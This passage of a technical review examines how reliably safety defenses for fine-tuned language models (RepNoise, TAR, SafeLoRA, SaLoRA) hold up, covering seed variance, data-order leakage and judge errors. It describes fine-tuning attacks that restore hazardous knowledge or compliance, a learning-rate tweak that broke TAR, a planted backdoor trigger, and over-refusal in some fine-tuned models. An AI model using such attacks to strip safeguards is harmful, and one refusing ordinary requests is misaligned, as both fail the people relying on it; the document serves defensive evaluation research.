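The seeds very probably controlled the defense's training rather than the attack, although the appendix doesn't specify. The table appears among tests of the defense's learning rate, number of epochs and β. The original attack also had no randomness for a seed to change, whereas RepNoise's training draws new noise at every step. If so, the three seeds in the RepNoise paper produced three different defended models, while Qi and colleagues used five seeds to attack a single defended model.

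A developer controls the first kind of seed, and an attacker controls the second. A developer could train RepNoise with ten seeds, attack each model repeatedly, and release the one that holds up best. This would be cheap for a 7-billion-parameter model, since the inventors put the cost of one defense run at about 2.80 Canadian dollars. But choosing a good seed may not be enough. The released checkpoint was one of the better models by the inventors' own test, since it reproduced the low published scores, but shuffled attacks still broke it.

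### The re-run by BECON's inventors

In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared RepNoise with their own method, BECON, by attacking Llama-2-7B with purely harmful data. They trained RepNoise themselves, on their own non-overlapping data, instead of using the released checkpoint. With one seed, BECON had the lower harm score under most attacks, but RepNoise won clearly under two of them. Nguyen and colleagues repeated those two attacks with two more seeds. Harm scores are percentages of the answers to 699 questions:

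| Attack | Method | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 | 14.84 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 | 1.66 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 | 20.06 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 | 0.79 |

Only the first seed favored RepNoise. In the 20-epoch attack, the average over three seeds favors BECON, but the uncertainty is larger than the difference:

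gap = 32.33 − 25.55 = 6.8 points

standard error = √(14.84²/3 + 1.66²/3) = 8.6 points

With so few runs, the 95% margin is about 36 points. RepNoise looked clearly better with the first seed, but these averages don't establish that it is better, or that BECON is. In the other attack, RepNoise's average is 0.75 points lower, with a standard error of 11.6, so the two methods are indistinguishable.

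The evidence for a difference in stability is much stronger. RepNoise's variance is about 80 times BECON's in the first attack and about 650 times in the second. If the two methods were equally variable and their scores followed a bell curve, a ratio at least this uneven would occur about 2.5% of the time in the first case and 0.3% in the second. (The bell curve is a doubtful assumption for RepNoise, so these probabilities are only a guide.)

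Nguyen and colleagues repeated only attacks that RepNoise had won, and a method is more likely to win when its score is unusually low by chance. Including the first seed therefore tends to lower RepNoise's average and widen its spread. On the two new seeds, which avoid this bias, BECON's average is lower than RepNoise's by 16.0 points in the first attack and 11.2 in the second. These results favor BECON more than the three-seed averages do, but two seeds are too few to settle the ranking. RepNoise is still less stable on the new seeds, where its scores differ by 7.4 and 4.0 points, while BECON's differ by less than 0.2.

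Nguyen and colleagues don't specify whether the seed changed the defense's training, the attack or both. For each method, the three seeds rank in the same order under both attacks. This could happen if each seed produced one defended model that they then attacked in two ways. It could also happen if each seed gave both attacks the same starting LoRA matrices or data order.

They have an interest in the result, since BECON is their method, and parts of the setup may have put RepNoise at a disadvantage. They used its published values of α and β, although its inventors had needed to search for new values for each model. They also started from a Llama-2 without Meta's safety training and ran their own alignment stage. RepNoise's inventors had found their method much weaker on a model without safety training. After the same attack, the defended chat model scored 0.10 and the defended model without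 safety training scored 0.69. Better settings or a different starting model might lower RepNoise's scores. The setup is less likely to explain RepNoise's instability, which both its inventors and Qi and colleagues had already reported.

The rest of the comparison between the two methods still relies on one seed. For example, after five epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, RepNoise had a harm score of 13.0% and BECON 1.0%. This 12-point difference is smaller than RepNoise's standard deviation in either of the repeated attacks. In the single-seed results, RepNoise's harm score unexpectedly fell from 13.0% to 9.6% as the learning rate rose from 0.00001 to 0.00005, then climbed to 54.5% at 0.0001. Replacing the middle score with its three-seed average of 32.7% gives a steady rise, as one would expect from increasingly strong attacks.

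## TAR and the overridden shuffling seed

RepNoise's developers tested it on a single data order because their code had shuffling turned off. The code for TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a later alignment-stage defense, had shuffling turned on, but a software library replaced the user's seeds with a default, so TAR's developers tested it on data orders already used in its training. They reported the fault and narrowed their claim after Qi and colleagues re-ran the attacks.

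### How TAR works

During training, TAR repeatedly attacks the model and adjusts its weights to keep it safe after each attack. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in two stages.

The first stage adds an ordinary safeguard. To restrict hazardous knowledge, they trained the model to turn hazardous text into fixed random activations, much as RepNoise does. This safeguard can be fragile, because the second stage is supposed to make it last. The second stage repeats the following cycle, 750 times for the knowledge version:

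1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. The data and learning rate vary between simulated attacks.
2. At intervals during the attack, measure the copy's safety on text that the attack didn't use.
3. Work out which change to the copy's weights would make it safer.
4. Work out which change to the original weights would preserve performance on harmless text.
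5. Apply both changes to the original weights and discard the copy.

The quantity that this training reduces is:

loss = λ_TR × (average of L_TR over the attacked copies) + λ_retain × L_retain

L_TR is low when an attacked copy is still safe, and L_retain is low when the model still handles harmless text well. For biosecurity, the developers set λ_TR to 4 and λ_retain to 1.

TAR takes a shortcut by applying the copy's change to the original weights. An exact calculation would trace how the copy's weights depend on the original ones through all 64 updates. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed amount added to the weights, so any change to the original weights changes the copy's weights by the same amount.

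The choice of L_TR matters a good deal. When the developers trained the model to raise the attacker's training loss, it learned to make that loss spike in the first few steps and then stay low. They got better results by rewarding high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its next-token predictions over the whole vocabulary. Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, so entropy can't exceed log(128,256), or 11.76. In the simulated attacks, this objective eventually kept entropy high at all 64 steps.

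### Restricted knowledge is different from refusal

Qi and colleagues re-tested the version of TAR that restricts biosecurity knowledge. This version is meant to make a model unable to help with harmful requests, rather than train it to refuse them. Both the original evaluation and the re-test used WMDP, 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons without asking for dangerous details. The harm score is the model's accuracy, and guessing among the four options gives 25%.

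This test needs no judge, and with 1,273 biosecurity questions, its 95% margin of error is only 2.4 points at 25% accuracy. The choice of questions therefore can't explain the large differences between runs described below.

Low accuracy on WMDP doesn't mean that a model refuses harmful requests. Qi and colleagues found that, before any attack, the first biosecurity checkpoint complied with 58.3% of SORRY-Bench prompts, compared with 22.2% for the original Llama and 32.2% for a retrained checkpoint.

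Tamirisa and colleagues also built a refusal version of TAR, which trains the model to prefer refusals over harmful answers after each simulated attack. Across five real attacks, it lowered average attack success on HarmBench from 72.5% to 63.9%. Before the attacks, however, the model with TAR was less safe than the one without it, at 31.4% against 14.7%. The paper also compares TAR with RepNoise, which scored 74.5%, but RepNoise was applied to a Llama-2 model, so the difference could come from the model as much as the defense. Qi and colleagues left the refusal version out of their re-test because its reported benefit was marginal.

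### The original claim and the re-run

In the original TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. They ran 28 attacks, most of them with 1,000 steps, after which the TAR model's biosecurity accuracy averaged 31.3%. This was 39.2 points below the undefended model's 70.5%, out of a possible reduction of 45.5 points. Models protected by four other methods of restricting knowledge scored between 57.2% and 60.1% after the attacks.

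The paper disclosed that the two LoRA attacks broke the defense, but this is hard to see in the average across all 28 attacks. Even if both restored accuracy to 65%, they would raise the average by less than 3 points. Qi and colleagues criticize the average for this reason, and because 20 of the 28 attacks were variations of the same fine-tuning on the same dataset.

They chose three of the original 1,000-step attacks and ran each one five times on a released TAR checkpoint. They used the developers' program but shuffled the dataset themselves before passing it in. The original paper had reported accuracy near chance after two of these attacks and about 45% after the third, and all three figures fell within the range of the new runs. But for each attack, the highest accuracy across the five runs was above 60%, so TAR's gain is about 10 points at most.

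The re-test also varied two other parts of the attack:

- **The training program.** Attacks with Hugging Face's standard trainer generally succeeded more consistently than attacks with the developers' own program, as they had against RepNoise.
- **The settings.** A small change to the learning-rate schedule, which needed no noticeable extra computing, made the attack largely succeed every time.

Fine-tuning with the new schedule largely restored accuracy on the hazardous questions, even when the training text was the harmless biology that TAR was meant to preserve. Qi and colleagues conclude that the model had kept the hazardous knowledge. They are probably right, but a language model had sorted the biology text by topic, and some relevant material may have ended up in the harmless part.

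They also looked at why TAR resisted some attacks. In those runs, the first updates were extremely large and the training loss rose sharply, and they suspect that these updates damaged the model. With the altered schedule, the loss spike largely disappeared. If TAR's protection depends on the first few updates damaging the model, the examples in the first few batches could decide whether an attack succeeds, which would explain why the data order matters so much.

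### The seed that had no effect

In their revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues confirm that TAR's robustness at 1,000 steps varies with the data order. They traced the earlier, steadier results to a Hugging Face sampler, which sets the order of examples when training runs on several GPUs. The sampler replaced the user's seed with a default one.

Qi and colleagues had already described this fault in an appendix. They found that preparing the data for several GPUs could either reset the seed or remove the shuffling, so they shuffled the dataset beforehand. The developers added in their reply that, as a result, the data orders in their original tests were a subset of those used in TAR's training.

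This is leakage between training and test conditions. The main hazardous dataset supplied 6,046 examples to the attack program, and a simulated attack of 64 steps with 64 examples per step uses 4,096 of them. A test attack with the same data, order and batch size would start with the same batches as an attack that TAR had trained the model to withstand. The match would cover only the first 64 of 1,000 steps, but those include the early updates that the defense seems to depend on.

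Leakage usually means that the same examples appear in both training and testing, as with the BeaverTails questions in the RepNoise experiments. In TAR, some overlap was deliberate, since an attacker might well have similar data. The order of the examples in testing should still have been new, because a developer can't know how an attacker will shuffle the data.

The leak can't explain all of the original results. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported resistance to attacks with a hazardous dataset kept out of TAR's training, so no order of those examples could have leaked. Qi and colleagues didn't include that dataset in their re-run. They showed that the defense fails under some orders of the data used in TAR's training, but how often it fails on data kept out of training is less clear.

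### Why averaging over seeds would not have helped

Repeating the experiment with several seeds and reporting the average and spread, as is usually advised, would have made the result look more reliable without making it more reliable, because the shuffling seed was overridden.

If an attack succeeds with 40% of all data orders, five different orders have a 92% chance (1 − 0.6^5) of including at least one success. If the sampler replaces all five seeds with the same default, the researcher runs one order five times, and the chance of seeing a success stays at 40%, or falls below that if TAR's training included the order. The five scores will also be almost identical, so the reported spread will be close to zero. In the earlier formula for the variance of a mean score, the S in the seed term σ²seed/S has to be the number of different orders, which is one here, however many seeds the paper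 lists.

Averaging over more runs can't remove the bias either if they all use data orders from TAR's training, because those orders are likely to favor the defense. A single order not used in its training would give an unbiased, though uncertain, estimate.

Reading the program might not have revealed the problem, because the code did request shuffling. A replicator needs to check which examples the model actually receives:

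1. Give every training example a permanent ID.
2. Record the IDs in each batch as they reach the model, after the software has divided the data among the GPUs. A log made earlier would show the order the researcher requested, which may differ from the one the model gets.
3. Compare the logs of runs with different seeds. If the orders match, the runs aren't independent tests of data order.
4. Compare the test logs with logs of the simulated attacks from the defense's own training. If a test order also appears there, it has leaked.

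For a large dataset, saving a short fingerprint of the first few batches is enough. Two independent shuffles of 6,046 examples have practically no chance of producing the same first batch of 64, so a single match shows something is wrong.

People who have only the training curves can also do a quick check. When researchers train all of a model's weights from the same checkpoint, there are no randomly initialized LoRA matrices, so the first loss value depends almost entirely on the first batch. If that value agrees to several decimal places across supposedly different seeds, the model probably received the same examples each time.

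Qi and colleagues shuffled the dataset before passing it to the sampler. This avoids the problem whether the sampler resets the seed or stops shuffling, but only if the seed for the earlier shuffle changes between runs, so the log is still worth keeping.

### Hazardous text in the data meant to be kept

The developers also found a fault in TAR's "retain set", the data used to preserve the model's other knowledge. A general instruction dataset in this set contained a significant amount of the material that the model was supposed to lose, so TAR's training was preserving and suppressing some of the same knowledge.

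Qi and colleagues had found a likely symptom. The first checkpoint scored 24.0% with the standard WMDP format, about the same as guessing. When they put the questions in Llama's chat format and read the model's whole answer, accuracy rose above 45% without any fine-tuning. The checkpoint still had much of the knowledge, but the standard format didn't elicit it.

Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the data and retrained TAR with the same method and settings. The new checkpoint stayed near chance in both formats, although it often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense.

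Qi and colleagues used this retrained checkpoint for their shuffled attacks at the developers' request, so contamination can't explain why those attacks succeeded. The published scores they compared with probably came from the first checkpoint, so the two sets of results differ in the defense's training run as well as the data order. This matters little for the main finding, because the five runs of each attack all started from the same checkpoint and still gave very different results.

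### What the exchange settled

Both groups agree that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depends on the data order, which weakens the original claim of resistance over thousands of steps. They also agree about the sampler, the contamination in the first release and TAR's weakness to LoRA. The revised paper is worded more cautiously. A caption that said TAR "remains robust" to attacks far longer than those in its training now says it "can be robust".

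The developers maintain that TAR holds for 500 steps. They repeated one attack with five data orders, and the attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps each time before the runs diverged. They report the same pattern for nearly all their other attacks. The revised tests consist of 26 attacks of 500 steps, each run with three seeds. Average biosecurity accuracy in these tests was 35.2%, about 35 points better than the undefended model but slightly worse than the original 31.3%, even though the attacks were at most half as long.

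The 1,000-step runs by Qi and colleagues don't contradict this claim, since an attack that succeeds after 1,000 steps may not have succeeded after 500. But the 26 revised attacks leave out the learning-rate schedule that had worked consistently, so the claim hasn't been tested against one of the attacks most likely to refute it. The revised tables also report averages over seeds. If one data order in five broke the defense, there would be about a 50% chance that three runs included no such order, and if they did include one, averaging would partly hide the failure.

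A limit of 500 steps is also a modest obstacle, because an attacker can train for longer. But 500 steps is nearly eight times the length of TAR's simulated attacks, and Tamirisa and colleagues found that lengthening those attacks from 8 to 64 steps made the resistance last longer. A developer could therefore get more protection by using more compute in training, though nobody has shown that this removes the dependence on data order.

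TAR may be more useful against accidental loss of the safeguard. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biosecurity model on economics texts, its accuracy on economics questions rose by 5.0 points, while its biosecurity accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. Harmless biology text can restore the hazardous knowledge, but economics is a more distant subject and the learning rate was a tenth of the one in the re-run attacks, which may explain why the safeguard largely held. The result is encouraging for users who fine-tune on unrelated material at a low learning rate, but it is weak evidence about other users.

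The refusal version's scores are identical in the original and revised papers, so the developers probably didn't rerun those experiments after fixing the sampler. The same leak is unlikely in this version, because its test attacks used a different dataset from the simulated ones. But the paper doesn't report how much the refusal scores vary across seeds, and a gain of 8.6 points is small enough for differences between training runs to matter.

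## SafeLoRA and SaLoRA on Llama and Qwen models

SafeLoRA and SaLoRA are meant for people who want to adapt a chat model with LoRA and keep it safe. This is an easier problem than the one RepNoise and TAR address, which is withstanding attackers who want a harmful model. The papers that introduced SafeLoRA and SaLoRA mainly used Llama models. Other researchers have since tried SafeLoRA on Qwen models with mixed results, and one group dropped SaLoRA from a comparison after failing to reproduce its performance.

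### How SafeLoRA works

SafeLoRA repairs a model after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, with no further training or data. For each weight matrix that LoRA adapted, the procedure is:

1. Subtract the base weights from the chat model's weights to get the safe direction: V = W_aligned − W_unaligned.
2. Build a matrix C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.
3. Multiply the LoRA update ΔW by C, and compute the cosine similarity between CΔW and ΔW. A similarity of 1 means that they point the same way.
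4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, leave the update alone.

Hsu and colleagues call this a projection. A true projection keeps the part of an update that lies in the safe directions at full size and removes the rest. The exact formula for one is V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, but they use C because it takes about 1/250 of the time to compute and gave slightly lower harm in their tests. (If V is square and has an inverse, the exact formula gives the identity matrix, which would change nothing. It did reduce harm in their tests, so some of the matrices may have had no inverse, or rounding errors may have mattered.)

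C rescales every direction. For an n-by-n matrix, the average scaling factor is:

average factor = ‖V‖ / n

This equals the typical (root-mean-square) size of V's entries. If chat training changed a typical weight by 0.001, C would shrink an update about a thousandfold in an average direction, and less in the few directions where V is largest. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on size, so the test in step 3 can't detect the shrinkage.

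SafeLoRA may therefore work largely by deleting most of the update from the matrices it corrects. The original results fit this. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2 had an attack success rate of 95.76%. Correcting every adapted matrix reduced this to 3.03%, the same as before fine-tuning, and returned the model's general ability rating to about its starting level (6.34 out of 10, compared with 6.31). Deleting the update is fine when all of it is harmful, but otherwise it also removes what the user wanted the model to learn. *CSULoRA* (2026), a later method that uses the same difference between chat and base weights, keeps the safest part of the update intact and shrinks the rest by graded amounts.

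### SafeLoRA's original results

In a more realistic test, Hsu and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples into 1,000 dialogue summaries and corrected only some of the matrices:

| Model | Attack success, undefended | With SafeLoRA | Gain | Change in summary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.5% | 8.8% | 36.7 points | −0.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20.6% | 10.3% | 10.3 points | −0.3 |
| Gemma | 93.3% | 32.4% | 60.9 points | −3.5 |

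SafeLoRA made all three models safer, but the Gemma model still complied with about a third of the harmful prompts. On the harmless Alpaca data, the attack success rate for Llama-2 fell from 86.7% to 6.7%.

An appendix repeats the Llama-2 summary experiment with what appear to be the same settings. Attack success was 18.2% without the defense and 12% with it, a drop of 6 points compared with 37 the first time. Every percentage in the main results is consistent with a test of 330 prompts. If that was the test size, the undefended score changed by 90 answers between the two experiments. The data mix may have differed slightly, but the change more likely came from training the model a second time.

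### How SaLoRA works

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, protect activations during fine-tuning. They first trained a simple classifier on Llama-2's activations to recognize harmful prompts paired with safe answers. After LoRA fine-tuning, the same classifier's accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer. They concluded that fine-tuning had changed the activations that trigger refusals, and designed SaLoRA to keep them stable:

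1. Run about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the model, and record the output of each adapted layer.
2. Find the 32 directions that account for most of this output. Call them U.
3. Build a fixed matrix C = I − UUᵀ, which removes those directions from anything it multiplies.
4. Fine-tune with the layer computing W′x + CBAx, where B and A are the trainable LoRA matrices.

B and A start from parts of the original weights that matter for the user's task. W′ is the original matrix minus the starting value of CBA, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins.

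B and A can't add anything to the 32 protected directions of that layer's output, whatever they learn. But a Llama-2-7B layer has 4,096 output directions, and the adapter can still change the other 4,064. Those changes alter the inputs to later layers, so the protection is exact for one layer but only approximate for the whole model.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on Alpaca for one epoch and had Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, judge the answers. With a LoRA rank of 16, the harm scores were:

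| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA, then SafeLoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

The gains are large on every model tested, but the experiment included no Qwen model and the paper gives only one score for each setting. The test prompts also favor SaLoRA. Li and colleagues used 70% of AdvBench to find the protected directions and the other 30% for the test, and the two parts probably resemble each other because AdvBench is repetitive.

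On Llama-2 with Alpaca, SafeLoRA removed 34% of the harm in this experiment, compared with 92% in the original experiment by Hsu and colleagues. The two experiments used different judges. Hsu and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. Li and colleagues also call SafeLoRA unstable because its performance depends on its settings.

### SafeLoRA on newer Llama and Qwen models

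Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran the broadest independent test of SafeLoRA on Llama and Qwen models. They argue that researchers should choose training settings by how well the model learns its task, as a real user would, because arbitrary settings can make a defense look good or bad.

They fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on five harmless datasets: Alpaca, GSM8K, Science10k (science questions with worked reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage). They used four LoRA settings, combining a rank of 16 or 64 with training on either two attention matrices per block or all linear layers, for a total of 80 runs. Each run lasted five epochs, which gave 20 checkpoints for each pair of model and dataset.

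Each checkpoint answered 1,840 harmful prompts: 700 from BeaverTails-Evaluation, 500 other BeaverTails prompts that GPT-4o had classified as clearly harmful, 440 from SORRY-Bench and 200 from XSTest. Llama Guard 3 labeled answers as harmful or safe. The SORRY-Bench judge separately assessed whether the model had complied.

The comparison with SafeLoRA covers the four datasets with checkable answers. The table below shows the most accurate checkpoint for each method. The margins come from the usual formula for two separate samples of 1,840 prompts.

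| Dataset | Model | Harm, LoRA | Harm, SafeLoRA | Gain (95% margin) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-1B | 11.23% | 7.23% | 4.0 (±1.9) | −3.1 |
| | Llama-8B | 6.93% | 3.18% | 3.8 (±1.4) | −0.7 |
| | Qwen-4B | 8.46% | 6.94% | 1.5 (±1.7) | +6.3 |
| | Qwen-8B | 7.03% | 5.86% | 1.2 (±1.6) | +4.8 |
| Science10k | Llama-1B | 10.76% | 8.27% | 2.5 (±1.9) | −8.0 |
| | Llama-8B | 3.62% | 6.72% | −3.1 (±1.4) | −4.1 |
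| | Qwen-4B | 14.15% | 8.31% | 5.8 (±2.0) | +1.5 |
| | Qwen-8B | 5.71% | 9.74% | −4.0 (±1.7) | −1.8 |
| ARC | Llama-1B | 10.65% | 4.77% | 5.9 (±1.7) | −1.0 |
| | Llama-8B | 6.51% | 5.17% | 1.3 (±1.5) | 0.0 |
| | Qwen-4B | 48.74% | 5.75% | 43.0 (±2.5) | −1.0 |
| | Qwen-8B | 35.76% | 18.62% | 17.1 (±2.8) | +0.8 |
| BoolQ | Llama-1B | 17.14% | 17.12% | 0.0 (±2.4) | −0.8 |
| | Llama-8B | 7.78% | 10.02% | −2.2 (±1.8) | −0.1 |
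| | Qwen-4B | 5.18% | 5.21% | 0.0 (±1.4) | −0.1 |
| | Qwen-8B | 7.10% | 8.16% | −1.1 (±1.7) | −0.4 |

When Llama-8B was fine-tuned on GSM8K, SafeLoRA more than halved the harm score and reduced accuracy only from 68.46% to 67.78%. The researchers also report that the SafeLoRA checkpoint with the lowest harm score reduced harm to 2.50%, but its accuracy fell to 49.73%, losing 83% of the gain from fine-tuning.

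For Qwen-8B on Science10k, harm rose from 5.71% with plain LoRA to 9.74% with SafeLoRA. Even the least harmful SafeLoRA checkpoint had a harm score of 6.57%, and its accuracy was ten points below plain LoRA's.

These two cases differ in dataset as well as model family, so they don't show that SafeLoRA works on Llama and fails on Qwen. On Science10k, SafeLoRA made Llama-8B more harmful too, and the gains for the two 8B models have the same sign on all four datasets. Llama-1B and Qwen-4B also agree, with gains on three datasets and almost no change on BoolQ. In these results, the dataset and perhaps model size are better predictors than model family of whether SafeLoRA reduces harm.

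Vishnubhotla and colleagues report a difference between model families, in which SafeLoRA consistently makes the Llama models safer and less capable. The safety claim holds for the least harmful SafeLoRA checkpoint, but the comparison unfairly favors that checkpoint. The researchers picked it from up to 20 candidates using the same prompts on which they report its score, and they compared it with a plain LoRA checkpoint picked for accuracy.

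The accuracy results do differ by family. On GSM8K, SafeLoRA raised the accuracy of both Qwen models by more than sampling error can explain, but it did not raise the accuracy of either Llama model.

### Sampling error and seeds

Ten of the 16 differences in harm exceed their margins. SafeLoRA reduced harm in seven of these and increased it in three. The gap between 5.71% and 6.57% for Qwen-8B could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 5.71% and 9.74% is too large to be chance.

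These margins account only for the choice of prompts. The paper reports no repeated seeds, and the spread in its charts is the variation among the four LoRA settings. The researchers picked the most accurate checkpoint for each method separately, so the two checkpoints being compared may come from different settings or epochs. In that case, seed variation doesn't cancel out as it would between a checkpoint and its own repaired version.

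Cao and colleagues found that scores on math and medical questions typically differed by about 1 point between seeds, which implies a standard deviation of 0.6. Adding that to the sampling error widens the margins to 2.2 points for Llama-8B on GSM8K and 2.4 for Qwen-8B on Science10k, and both differences still exceed their margins. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is more typical of instruction data, both margins would be about 7 points and neither difference would exceed them. Science10k's long explanations could make it more like instruction data than GSM8K is, so the Qwen-8B result is less certain than the Llama-8B result.

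### Incoherent answers and disagreeing measures

The largest gains in the table, for the Qwen models on ARC, probably come mostly from errors by the judge, Llama Guard. Models fine-tuned on ARC learn to answer with a single letter, and those fine-tuned on BoolQ learn to answer "True" or "False". They often answered harmful prompts the same way, and Llama Guard labeled many of these useless answers as harmful. For example, a Llama-8B model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard marked the reply as unsafe.

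Vishnubhotla and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is how unlikely a text is under another language model. For Qwen-4B, the harm score rose along with perplexity. SafeLoRA made the answers more coherent, so the judge made fewer of these errors, which made SafeLoRA appear more effective at reducing harm.

This error is large enough to create a false difference between the model families. SafeLoRA's average gain over all four datasets is 7.9 points on the Qwen models and 1.5 on the Llama models. Without ARC, the averages are 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers recommend reporting perplexity beside every harm score, or rewriting harmful prompts in the format of the fine-tuning task.

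The two judges sometimes gave conflicting results even on ordinary text. For Llama-1B trained on Alpaca, Llama Guard detected less harm after five epochs than after one, while the SORRY-Bench judge detected more compliance overall. Both results could be correct, because a model can comply harmlessly, for example by discussing a sensitive subject in general terms. But a researcher who used only one judge would reach a firm conclusion about whether longer training helps, and that conclusion would depend on the choice of judge.

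The choice of prompts could also reverse a conclusion. After training on GSM8K, Llama-8B's harm score fell well below its starting value on SORRY-Bench but rose above it on the 500 clearly harmful BeaverTails prompts. The same judge labeled both sets. BeaverTails carries the most weight in the combined scores because it supplies 65% of the prompts.

### The failed reproduction of SaLoRA

Zhang and colleagues left SaLoRA out of the GuardSpace comparison because their reproduction of it did worse than every baseline, but they give no scores for it. They also don't specify whether it did worse on harm, accuracy or both, or whether those baselines include undefended LoRA, which is first in their list.

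Their standard setup was very different from the one in the SaLoRA paper:

| | Li and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Alpaca, all harmless | 1,000 examples, 10% harmful |
| Epochs | 1 | 10 |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |
| LoRA rank | 16 or 32 | 8 |
| Judge | Llama Guard 3 | BeaverTails classifier |

The harmful training examples are the most plausible cause of the failure. Harmless data damages refusals as a side effect, and blocking 32 directions may be enough to prevent that. Harmful examples directly reward the model for complying, so training tends to increase compliance through the thousands of directions that SaLoRA leaves open. GuardSpace still worked in the same setup, but it blocks every direction that its harmful prompts activate, which is a much stricter constraint. If this explanation is right, both groups' results are correct and SaLoRA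 protects refusals only when the training data is harmless.

Zhang and colleagues may also have made a mistake in their re-implementation, which would be easy to do when following the SaLoRA paper. The paper gives a formula for the starting values of B and A, replaces it with a better-balanced one, and then refers to the first formula again in its implementation instructions. When Li and colleagues used ordinary starting values, SaLoRA learned its task less well than plain LoRA, so the choice matters a good deal. If Zhang and colleagues used the wrong formula, they could have got poor accuracy even if the method is sound.

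Tuning could also have contributed. A rank of 8 is lower than any in SaLoRA's main experiments, and the best number of protected directions may change with the data. Sensitivity to these settings would still count against SaLoRA, since its inventors present having no extra settings to tune as an advantage over SafeLoRA. Running SaLoRA on Alpaca with the original settings would have shown whether the implementation was faulty or the method doesn't carry over to new data.

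*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a different group, gives some reason to expect results to vary between models. The researchers tested attacks and defenses on small Llama and Qwen models under one protocol. In one experiment, they planted a hidden trigger that made models comply with harmful requests, then tried to remove it by training on 50 refusals. The trigger's success rate fell from 56% to 6% on the chat version of Qwen-4B, but rose from 82% to 88% on the chat version of Llama-3B and from 64% to 72% on the base version of Qwen-4B. The test had only 50 prompts, so the two increases amount to three or four answers each and could be chance, but the difference between the repair that worked and the two that didn't is real. The researchers conclude that how well a defense works depends on both the model's architecture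 and its existing safety training. This is indirect evidence about SaLoRA, because a planted trigger is different from ordinary safety erosion.

### How erosion differs in public fine-tunes

A defense's results can also appear to depend on the model family because fine-tuning damages the families differently. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared publicly available fine-tuned models with the chat models from the same line on 15 benchmarks, measuring both harmful compliance and refusal of harmless requests. The table gives the average loss in points, so a negative number is an improvement.

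| Starting model | Fine-tuned models | Loss of safety | Increase in over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 4.9 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | −0.7 | 20.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | −1.4 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

Among the small models, Llama lost safety and Qwen didn't, but the larger models show the opposite pattern. Neither small-model result is reliable, because a single model shifts each average. Llama-1B's average safety loss drops to 3.1 points without Meta's base model, which never had chat training. One small Qwen model, fine-tuned to call software functions, became 18.5 points safer. Without it, the small Qwens lost an average of 5.2 points, more than the Llamas.

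Among the small models, the two families differ more consistently in over-refusal, which rose by 9 to 30 points in all four Qwen models and by no more than 2 points in any Llama model. The cause may be the choice of training data, since each fine-tuned model had its own data and method. Han and Takahashi's labels are also noisy, as their three judges all agreed on only 22.4% of the answers.

If Qwen models do tend to become over-cautious, tests that use only harmful prompts won't detect it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts but not its 250 safe ones, so a model that had started refusing everything would have looked very safe in their harm scores.

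### Possible reasons for family differences

SafeLoRA's effect did differ between models in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who fine-tuned on GSM8K with 10% harmful data and corrected 40 layers:

| Model | Harm, LoRA | Harm, SafeLoRA | Accuracy before | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 56.0% | 36.0% | 13.8% | 23.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 30.0% | 10.4% | 49.0% | 66.4% | 50.4% |
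| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 6.0% | 77.2% | 69.8% | 77.0% |

SafeLoRA removed most of the harm and nearly all of the learning on Qwen, but left most of both on Llama-2. On Gemma, fine-tuning had lowered accuracy, and SafeLoRA returned it almost exactly to its starting point. The same setting seems to have undone most of the fine-tuning on Qwen and Gemma but little of it on Llama-2. A possible reason is that the amount of shrinkage in SafeLoRA's formula depends on how far the developer's chat training moved the weights, which need not be the same in every family. This is conjecture, but anyone with the weights could check it by comparing the size of each update before and after the correction.

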